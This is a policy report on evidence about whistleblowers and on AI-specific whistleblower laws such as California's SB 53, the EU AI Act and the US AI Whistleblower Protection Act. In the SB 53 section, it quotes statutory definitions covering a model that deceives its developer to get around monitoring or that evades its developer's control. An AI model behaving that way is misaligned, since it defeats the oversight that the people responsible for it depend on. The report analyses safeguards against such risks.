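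Only four of the whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Studying well-known cases distorts the 13% figure most, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous rarely become well known.

Half of the 30 first reported internally and half externally, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside. The even split probably understates how many people report internally first, because problems solved inside rarely become public. Suppose 100 employees find wrongdoing, and 90 tell their manager first while 10 go straight outside. If 80 of the 90 internal cases end there, because the manager acts or the employee gives up, the remaining 10 employees go outside too. That makes 20 public whistleblowers, half of whom started internally.

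Beri and Baker also recorded what had discouraged these people: fear of retaliation in 43–83% of cases, doubt that anyone would act in 40–83%, and the prospect of losing social standing in 47–77%. Everyone in the sample reported anyway, so these worries may well be more common, or stronger, among people who never did. AI insiders have described the same worries to AIWI.

### Employees who sued drug companies

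*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) uses a more systematic sample. The researchers identified 17 federal fraud cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers behind them. All had brought qui tam actions under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15–25%. Because the Justice Department helped to find the cases, the sample depends less on which cases became famous than Beri and Baker's does, but it includes only cases that succeeded.

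Of the 26 people who sued, 22 had worked for the company they sued. Eighteen of these 22 insiders first tried to fix the problem internally. Managers dismissed the complaints of 12 insiders and told them to follow orders, and assured another four that the conduct was legal. Eighteen insiders said the company then put pressure on them. Five lost their jobs, and five said the company had blackballed them with other employers.

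Courts kept the lawsuits secret at first, but some companies could guess who had filed one because they knew who had complained internally. An employee who tells her manager before going to a regulator may therefore lose some of her anonymity, even if the regulator keeps her name secret.

The cases took 4.9 years on average. The whistleblowers' payouts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million after fees and taxes, with a median of $3 million. Most still thought the money was small compared with the time and the damage to their careers, and only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry. One said she "would've been worth a lot more" if she had stayed and taken stock options. Yet 22 of the 26 felt they had done something important.

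All 26 whistleblowers said that the reward had not motivated them. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer to give an answer that sounds good, but some evidence supports their account. Only six had set out to bring this type of lawsuit. The others came to it through lawyers they had consulted about something else, or through family and friends. Money therefore can't explain most of the initial complaints, but it may have helped people continue for five years.

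The drug-company insiders raised concerns internally first slightly more often (82%) than the SEC award winners in AIWI's figures (about 75%). Both groups eventually reported outside their companies, so neither figure measures how often internal reports work.

### Whether rewards expose more fraud

To find out how rewards affect whistleblowing, researchers have to compare people who could earn one with people who couldn't. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), Dyck, Morse and Zingales came close to this comparison by tracing who exposed the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19%, ahead of industry regulators (16%), auditors and the media (14% each) and the SEC (6%). In a later analysis of 216 cases, employees' share was 17%, still the largest, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers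 are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

The American government pays for much of the country's health care, so an employee who reports fraud there can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. In the version of the study published in 2010, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The researchers also found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government didn't increase frivolous lawsuits.

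Rewards would have nearly tripled the employees' share if they explained the whole gap, but health care differs in other ways. Many of its employees belong to professions with their own ethical codes, and false bills are documents that employees can copy. The study also covers only frauds that came to light. Dyck and colleagues found that both money and access to information mattered, which fits the idea that employees report what they can prove.

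Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who compared companies covered by state laws that reward whistleblowers with companies that weren't. She concluded that rewards can also help to deter fraud. As with the health-care comparison, the states that chose to pay whistleblowers may have been stricter about fraud in other ways.

### Laboratory tests of money, conscience and legal protection

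In a laboratory, researchers know who saw the wrongdoing and who stayed silent, which nobody knows about a real company. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran an experiment in which lawbreaking benefited a firm and harmed the public, and an employee could report it. They varied whether reporting earned a reward and whether other people could express approval or disapproval of the employee.

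Rewards made people more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the motive of earning other people's approval. Public judgement made people report more when the public was aware of the harm, and less when it wasn't. An employee who knows of a danger that outsiders can't yet see may therefore expect disapproval for reporting it, and keep quiet.

Economists have long worried that paying people for a good deed makes them less willing to do it for its own sake, an effect they call crowding out. Wallmeier's 2023 review of the experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards increase reporting but that the evidence on crowding out is conflicting.

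Another experiment, reported in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), compared a rule that protected employees for reporting what they believed with a stricter rule that required facts. The belief-based rule produced more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports made the players acting as prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The stricter rule reduced these problems. This is a real objection to laws that require only an honest belief in a danger. However, low-performing employees in the game could gain by inventing a claim, and few AI researchers would have the same reason to invent a test result.

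In all these experiments, the players risk a small sum for an hour or so, among strangers, under rules that define wrongdoing. The experiments can show whether a reward makes people more likely to report, but not how large a reward would persuade someone to give up a career.

### Why the best rule depends on motives

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, showed that how a regulator should respond to tips depends on why people send them. They considered employees who want to clear their conscience, benefit society, or punish their employer.

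Suppose a regulator can't investigate every tip. An employee who only wants to clear her conscience will report anyway, because telling someone relieves her. An employee who wants to prevent harm will report only if she expects the regulator to act, so ignoring tips now will reduce the number that come in later. An employee with a grudge wants to see the company punished, and may report on weak evidence if the fine is large enough. Higher penalties could therefore bring in useful tips at one company and spiteful ones at another. Most real whistleblowers have mixed motives, which makes the ideal rule hard to calculate.

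Economists have also modelled how large whistleblower rewards should be. As Beri and Baker explain, Givati concluded in 2016 that the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting. It should stay below the fine, or the company and the whistleblower could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

Givati's work also suggests that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. A company has a reason to obey a rule only if obeying makes a fine less likely. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of paying a $100 million fine if it breaks the rule and a 5% chance if it obeys. Breaking the rule then adds 35% of $100 million, or $35 million, to its expected fines. If successful false reports raise the chance of a fine for obeying to 25%, the difference falls to $15 million. A company that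 would save $20 million by breaking the rule would then break it, though it would have obeyed when the difference was $35 million.

Regulators can prevent this by rejecting bad tips, but that takes staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. These numbers don't give a success rate, because awards often follow tips from earlier years, but they show how much sorting a reward programme involves.

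### What happened when three states narrowed NDAs

NDAs cover an estimated 57% of American employees. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) cites a study of contracts from trade-secret lawsuits. Of those contracts, 97% covered everything the employer considered confidential, and 40% had no exceptions, even for public information.

California, New Jersey and Illinois narrowed these agreements with laws that took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. California's law, the broadest, stopped employers from making staff sign away the right to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, and it applied to existing contracts. New Jersey's covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. All three left trade secrets protected. Other states didn't pass such broad laws, so researchers could compare what employees said in the two groups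 of states before and after the laws took effect.

#### Employer reviews

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) used about 3.7 million reviews from Glassdoor, where employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. The three states that narrowed NDAs also passed other rules against harassment at the same time, so the researchers compared industries as well as states to avoid a misleading result. If narrower NDAs made people more candid, ratings should fall most in industries where NDAs had been most common. A survey of 33,000 workers found that NDA use was 41% in construction and 70% in professional and technical services.

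The method, called triple differences, subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway. This table illustrates the method with invented numbers.

| | NDA-heavy industries | NDA-light industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating, states with new laws | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Change in rating, other states | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Estimated effect of narrowing NDAs | | | −0.06 |

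In the real data, ratings fell by an estimated 0.16 stars in an industry with average NDA use, or nearly 5% of the average rating of about 3.5. The share of five-star reviews fell by about 5 percentage points, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 2. Mentions of harassment increased by 22%, and people who left negative reviews were 23% less likely to hide their job title. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that the study appeared in a scientific journal in 2026 with slightly larger effects, a 6% fall in ratings and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment.

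The 5% figure compares an industry where 60% of workers have NDAs with one where nobody does, but no industry in the data is free of NDAs. The same estimate implies a difference of only about 0.08 stars between construction, which uses NDAs least, and professional services, which uses them most. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, which may account for part of the effect. News coverage of NDAs explained about a fifth of the fall in ratings, which suggests some people spoke because they had heard about the issue.

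Sockin and colleagues also found that ratings of employers in the same labour market spread further apart. Broad NDAs had apparently made bad employers look average. Similarly, an AI company with a poor test result can, by withholding it, look the same as companies that never ran the test.

#### Complaints, news stories and injuries

Filing a complaint with a regulator is closer to what an AI insider would have to do than posting a bad review, which carries little risk for the writer. Sexual-harassment complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26% in the three states. That estimate rests on a weaker comparison, because the agency's data don't separate industries and the #MeToo movement was encouraging such complaints at the time.

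The evidence on physical safety is more relevant, but mixed. Inspections that followed complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, rose by an estimated 43%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, and Covid gave workers new reasons to complain. But *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) found a significant increase in whistleblower-initiated inspections at facilities in states that restricted NDAs. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplaces also became safer after such laws. If both results are correct, employees complained more and employers responded by fixing some of the dangers.

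Holstead and colleagues counted articles in the business press from 2018 to 2021. Companies with headquarters in the three states received more coverage after the laws than companies elsewhere. The additional articles were negative, mostly covered legal problems and corporate responsibility, and more often cited employees. Coverage of financial results didn't change. Employees seem to have talked more about misconduct without talking more about finances, which is mildly reassuring for companies that fear losing all control over confidential information. But nobody measured whether leaks of technical secrets increased.

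The increase came only from companies that the press had already covered heavily, and mainly from those with many employees, where a source is harder to identify. The main weakness is that the researchers sorted companies by the location of their headquarters, though many of their employees worked in other states. They also had only one year of data from before the first law, in the middle of #MeToo, when reporters were looking for such stories anyway.

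#### Costs of the reforms

Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) summarises a study of a California law that banned NDAs in harassment and discrimination settlements, and reports that litigation patterns changed little. Critics had predicted that companies would stop settling harassment claims if they could no longer buy silence, but at least in that setting, companies had other reasons to settle.

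*Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* followed more than 50,000 American start-ups from 2014 to 2022 and found that they hired about 8% fewer women after states weakened NDAs in harassment cases. The decline was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated companies. Some employers evidently avoided hiring the people they thought most likely to complain. An AI company could react similarly to a whistleblower law by hiring fewer safety researchers or telling them less.

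#### The effect of publicity

Regulators can also encourage reports without changing any contract. OSHA used a cutoff rule to decide which safety violations to publicise in press releases, and facilities just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) used this rule to estimate the effect of a press release, and found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry. The increase was larger when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme or a whistleblower's role in the case. Inspections and detected violations also increased, and injuries fell.

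This is some of the most convincing evidence that tips prevent harm, because the cutoff is close to random. It also suggests that many employees knew of a problem and stayed silent until they learned that someone would act on a report.

### What carries over to AI companies

The state laws changed what people said about unlawful conduct, a category that employees and lawyers roughly understood. Permission to discuss unlawful acts would not help many AI safety researchers, since the dangers they find may be legal. The NDA studies support a law that explicitly names safety information more than one that refers only to illegality. Even so, the effect of such a law could differ considerably in size from the effects in those studies, since a researcher who discloses a test result takes a greater risk than someone who posts an anonymous review.

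The tobacco industry is a closer comparison than most fraud cases because selling cigarettes was legal. Jeffrey Wigand, a former employee of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, tried to reveal the health risks of cigarettes after the company fired him in 1992. As Holstead and colleagues recount, the company sued him under his NDAs, and the television network CBS at first held back an interview with him. His case shows that an NDA can delay a warning about a lawful product, but not how often this happens.

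An investigator can usually prove fraud afterwards from invoices, emails and bank records, but a prediction about an AI model is much harder to check. If a researcher says that a release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and nothing happens, she may still have been right. Regulators who struggle to tell dangerous models from safe ones will also punish careful companies almost as often as careless ones. In Givati's terms, this will shrink the gap in expected punishment that makes companies obey.

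This problem is much smaller for tips about specific facts, which a regulator can check against a company's records. The evidence about fraud therefore applies reasonably well to concealed test results and broken safety promises, but poorly to disagreements about how much risk is acceptable.

The median drug-company whistleblower received $3 million, about twice OpenAI's average stock pay per employee, and most of those interviewed still thought it was too little. It may take a very large fine to produce a reward that matters to an AI researcher. Suppose an engineer expects to forfeit $3 million in unvested shares if she reports, and believes there is a 10% chance that her report will lead to a fine, of which she would receive 30%. For her expected reward to match her loss, the fine would have to be $3 million ÷ (0.10 × 0.30) = $100 million. If the shares tripled in value, it would have to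 be $300 million. She might also wait five years for the money.

Rewards could still help people with less to lose, such as contractors, or employees who have already been dismissed and need to pay a lawyer. But a reward that is a share of a penalty can't be paid where no law provides for a penalty.

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their safety staff often know one another. A whistleblower blackballed by one employer, as some drug-company insiders were, could be shut out of much of the field. Beri and Baker think this makes the social consequences of whistleblowing unusually severe in AI. But leading AI researchers can probably find new work more easily than drug-company sales staff could.

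Small teams also make anonymity harder. The rise in negative news came mainly from companies with many employees, while only six people at an AI company may know about a dangerous test result. AI companies are famous, however, so journalists will listen to an insider who decides to talk.

The 57–67% retaliation figure is not a reliable estimate for AI companies. It comes from a small sample of famous people, 43% of them in cases about governments, and the true rate in AI could be much lower or higher. The habit of reporting internally first is more likely to carry over to AI companies, since it was common in very different workplaces.

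## Whistleblower laws written for AI companies

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI company employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. In August 2026, the European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people and more kinds of danger than SB 53, but it has not passed.

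| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants, and people who help them report | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of the AI Act | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger, or weak security against theft |
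| To whom | Managers, some colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public | Managers, some colleagues, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| What happens to an NDA | The company may not make or enforce one that prevents a protected report | It cannot remove the protection, even for trade secrets | It cannot waive the employee's rights |
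| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and legal fees | Set by each country, including compensation and temporary relief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

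The law protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include loss of control over a model, if someone is injured as a result. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

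A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

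- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Many serious dangers fall below this threshold. If a model could help criminals shut down a small hospital and five patients would probably die, that would not count as a catastrophic risk. Neither would a chatbot that encouraged 200 people to harm themselves over a year, because no single incident would harm more than 50 people.

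Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the threshold. This is true of reports about danger, but a covered employee can also report that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. Those rules forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. An employee who knows that a published summary is misleading can report that without showing that the danger is as great as the company's critics fear.

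#### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously within the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is a lower standard than for a report to the attorney general. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused.

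The directors would therefore hear about the six engineers' test result even if their manager ignored it. But the engineers found the problem a month before the launch, and a quarterly report might not reach the board until two months after the launch. The channel is better suited to exposing a pattern of ignored warnings than to stopping a particular release.

#### Who is left out

Earlier versions of SB 53 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The enacted definition excludes them, along with most of a company's own staff. Jacob Coxon, for example, was a pretraining researcher, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). He helped build models rather than assess their dangers, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered him even if he had found a hidden test result before he resigned. An employee in a borderline role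 can't be sure that a court would count risk assessment as part of her job.

Other employees still have some protection from section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of any violation of state law, including SB 53. A product engineer who learns that her company published a misleading risk report can therefore use the older statute. However, section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets that SB 53 lacks. If the engineer finds a dangerous model but no violation, neither statute protects her.

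SB 53's transparency rules also make the federal trade-secret immunity more useful. That immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law, and misleading the public about a catastrophic risk now violates California law. This helps employees whether or not SB 53 covers them.

#### Use so far

There is little public evidence of whether anyone has used SB 53's protections. No retaliation case under the law appears to have become public by late 2026. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about covered employees' reports.

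The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed might have difficulty bringing a first case under SB 53, which protects only reports made within the company or to government. OpenAI objected to their contacts with outside researchers, among other things. To succeed, they would have to show that internal warnings about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 had contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

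### How the EU protects AI insiders

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower law, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. The article took effect on 2 August 2026. Each member state has turned the Directive into national law, so an employee in Paris would rely on French law in a French court.

A whistleblower's report must concern a breach of the law, as under most American statutes. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A researcher who believes her company released a model with inadequate safeguards can often point to a duty it may have broken. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. She must have reasonable grounds to believe her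 information is true.

This framework is harder to apply to a danger that stays inside the company. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so a worrying prototype that only employees use may not breach it.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its reporting tool in November 2025, just over eight months before Article 87 took effect. People who used the tool during that time had to rely on EU laws about other subjects, such as product safety and privacy, for protection against retaliation. The tool accepts reports in any official EU language and lets the office send questions and updates to people who report anonymously. Employees can use it without first telling their company.

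She can also go to the press, under stricter conditions. The Directive protects a public disclosure if she first reported to an authority, directly or after trying her company, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Authorities normally have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. She can skip reporting to an authority if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

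A whistleblower isn't liable for breaking an NDA or revealing a trade secret if she met the Directive's conditions and reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach of law. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove it had other reasons.

These rules protect an engineer in San Francisco much less. She can send a report to the AI Office, but if her American employer fires her under an American contract, a European court may have no power over the dispute. The federal trade-secret immunity would not cover her report either.

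The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes slightly further than the Directive. It lists not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks as a sign of a healthy risk culture, even if the workers don't suspect a breach. But this is an example of good practice for companies that signed the code, and a dismissed employee can't easily sue over it.

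### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in the US Senate on 15 May 2025. Its lead sponsor is Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who questioned OpenAI about its NDAs in 2024. The House companion bill is H.R.3460. Grassley's office reported that 22 groups had written to the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it.

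The bill covers any employer that uses AI, and its definition of AI excludes only common products with AI built in, such as word processors. Employees of a bank could therefore use it, as could those of a frontier developer. It protects employees who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a company's failure to deal with a serious danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system.

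The provision on theft is broad, because the employee doesn't have to show that anyone ignored the problem or that a theft would hurt people. William Saunders's testimony to a Senate subcommittee about flaws that would have let OpenAI's staff steal GPT-4 would clearly qualify. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors about weak protection against foreign spies is less clearly covered, because the bill protects internal reports to supervisors and to people "working for the employer" with authority to act, and an outside director may not count.

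#### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The bill protects employees who report a danger only if they reasonably believe that there has been a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal civil servants can report a danger without having to believe that anyone failed to respond appropriately to it.

Suppose the six engineers tell Congress that their model can break into well-defended networks. The company has added a filter that stops nine out of ten malicious requests, and calls this an appropriate response. The engineers reply that an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so the engineers can't know in advance whose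 view a court would find reasonable.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, recommends deleting the condition. It argues that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that even a cosmetic safeguard would give the company a defence. This slightly overstates the burden, because the engineers would have to prove only that they reasonably believed both points. Still, a company with good lawyers could dispute for years whether those beliefs were reasonable.

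The condition causes a more basic problem at the start of a case. Nearly everyone who raises a concern starts by telling someone like a manager. An engineer who finds a danger in the morning and tells her manager that afternoon isn't reporting a failure to respond, because the company has had no time to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect that conversation unless she also suspects a violation of federal law or a risk of theft.

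The condition has a plausible purpose, since frontier developers routinely find and fix dangerous behaviour in unfinished models, and regulators would gain little from hearing about each case. But the requirement that the danger be "substantial and specific" should already exclude most problems that a company has fixed.

#### NDAs and arbitration

Under the US Senate text, no contract, company policy or condition of employment can waive the rights the bill creates. The company also can't require arbitration before the employee seeks relief under the bill. Arbitration is private, so this would keep the company from moving a retaliation case out of public view.

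An employee who knows the law could therefore ignore an NDA when reporting to Congress. But the bill would not stop a company from asking new staff to sign a broad NDA that appears to forbid such reports. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, because an unenforceable clause can still frighten people who have never read the statute. SB 53 already bans contracts that prevent protected reports, but only for covered employees.

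The bill also leaves a conflict with trade-secret law unresolved. An employee could report a danger to a regulator under the bill even if the company had broken no law, but federal trade-secret immunity requires a "suspected violation of law," and her report might not concern one. Because the bill protects only "lawful" acts, the company could argue that she broke trade-secret law and lost her protection. She would answer that Congress is unlikely to have meant to invite a report and let the company punish her for making it. Congress could settle this with one sentence extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

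#### Double back pay

An employee who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses and legal costs. To seek these remedies, she would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial.

Doubling her lost salary may not compensate her, because so much of her pay is in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether employees can recover unvested shares. The table shows what an engineer might receive after losing a year's pay.

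| | Typical Anthropic engineer | Engineer with $300,000 salary and $1.5 million in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost in one year | $557,000 | $1.8 million |
| Double back pay, salary only | About $480,000 to $620,000 | $600,000 |
| Double back pay, shares included | About $1.1 million | $3.6 million |

For the typical Anthropic engineer, doubling the salary roughly makes up for leaving out the shares. The second engineer, who receives the average stock pay at OpenAI, would recover only a third of what she lost. The table values shares at the time of the grant, so her shortfall would be larger if the price had risen. She might recover some of the shortfall as compensatory damages, but she couldn't count on that when deciding whether to report. Gitau and colleagues propose including equity in the definition of back pay.

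Whistleblowers could also miss a deadline under the bill without realizing it. The bill allows up to six years for a court action, but a whistleblower must first complain to the Department of Labor, under procedures borrowed from a law that gives airline workers 90 days to complain. Unless Congress sets a different limit, a dismissed engineer who spends four months looking for a lawyer might be too late.

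#### Cover for outside evaluators

Evaluators at an organisation such as METR may see that a developer has left a bad result out of its report, but they work for METR, not the developer. The bill protects people from their own employer, so it would do little to stop the developer from retaliating. The developer could end an evaluator's access to its models or press METR to take her off the project.

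Gitau and colleagues propose to protect any person or organisation that has access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. They would extend the ban on retaliation to companies that can influence an evaluator's work through a contract. The evaluator could go directly to court if a complaint to the Department of Labor made no sense in her case.

Congress has made this kind of correction before. After the Enron scandal, it protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud against shareholders. The Department of Labor read the law narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to employees of subsidiaries in 2010. The Supreme Court later held that the law also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

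Wider protection for outside evaluators could make developers more cautious about giving them access, which is mostly voluntary. A company that fears being sued whenever it ends a partnership might start fewer. That risk seems acceptable if the evaluators are meant to check the company's claims, because evaluators who are afraid to report a missing test give the public false reassurance.

#### The other amendments proposed in July 2026

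Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and reports to state regulators. Otherwise, an employee who reported only a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection. They would also protect people who help a colleague make a report and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

Several amendments concern retaliation. Under one, courts would presume that punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the company could show otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where this could matter. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The presumption would have made OpenAI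 produce its evidence, but only if the law covered her concerns. SB 53 probably didn't, because harm to individual children rarely reaches its threshold.

Many researchers in the United States depend on an employer to sponsor their visas, so if they are dismissed they can also lose the right to stay. Gitau and colleagues would count it as retaliation if an employer withdrew sponsorship after an employee made a report. Their proposal would give the employee a work permit and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending.

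They would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $200 million, far more than any award of double back pay in the table. Managers could face fines and prison. The threat of prison might deter retaliation, but it might also make cautious managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever complained.

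Finally, they would protect public disclosure under conditions similar to the EU's. This is probably the amendment least likely to pass, because by their own account American law has no precedent for it.

### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, before Congress's recess, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure skips committee work and a recorded vote, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt failed. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked fast-track attempts for two AI safety bills that month, though Grassley's may not have been one of them. His bill was still pending on 5 November.

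One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the failure is weak evidence of how a full vote would go. But the bill does need floor time, which is scarce at the end of a Congress. Talks on a broader AI safety bill between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

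Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. The amendment is probably the best remaining route this year. At the end of November, lawmakers were still negotiating the bill, and much of the argument was about chip exports.

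If the amendment fails too, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship, but half of the bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority could well help it. A new bill would also let the sponsors adopt the July amendments without reopening an agreed text.

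### Other federal proposals and state laws

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes whistleblower protections in section 113. Sayidali and colleagues consider them a step forward "to an extent" but prefer Grassley's bill. The draft would also require the largest developers to have two outside audits a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

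The sponsors later divided the draft among several House committees. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft's safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office said the plan would replace state frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. But by November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules.

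SB 53 protects covered employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law's transparency rules. If federal law overrode those rules, employees could use SB 53 only to report catastrophic dangers, even if Congress left its whistleblower section unchanged.

Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026 that would also override SB 53. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the bill would require registered outside evaluators to report imminent risks to the government within 72 hours. The government could ask a court to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

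A duty to report would give evaluators a strong defense against a developer that accused them of breaking an NDA. It wouldn't help an employee whose company had kept the evaluators from seeing the relevant test. Employees would be worse off than they are now if a federal law replaced SB 53 without protecting them.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and whistleblowers don't have to identify a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states, although Illinois's general law has a similar standard. AI company staff in New York or Illinois may be better protected in this respect than many of their colleagues in California.

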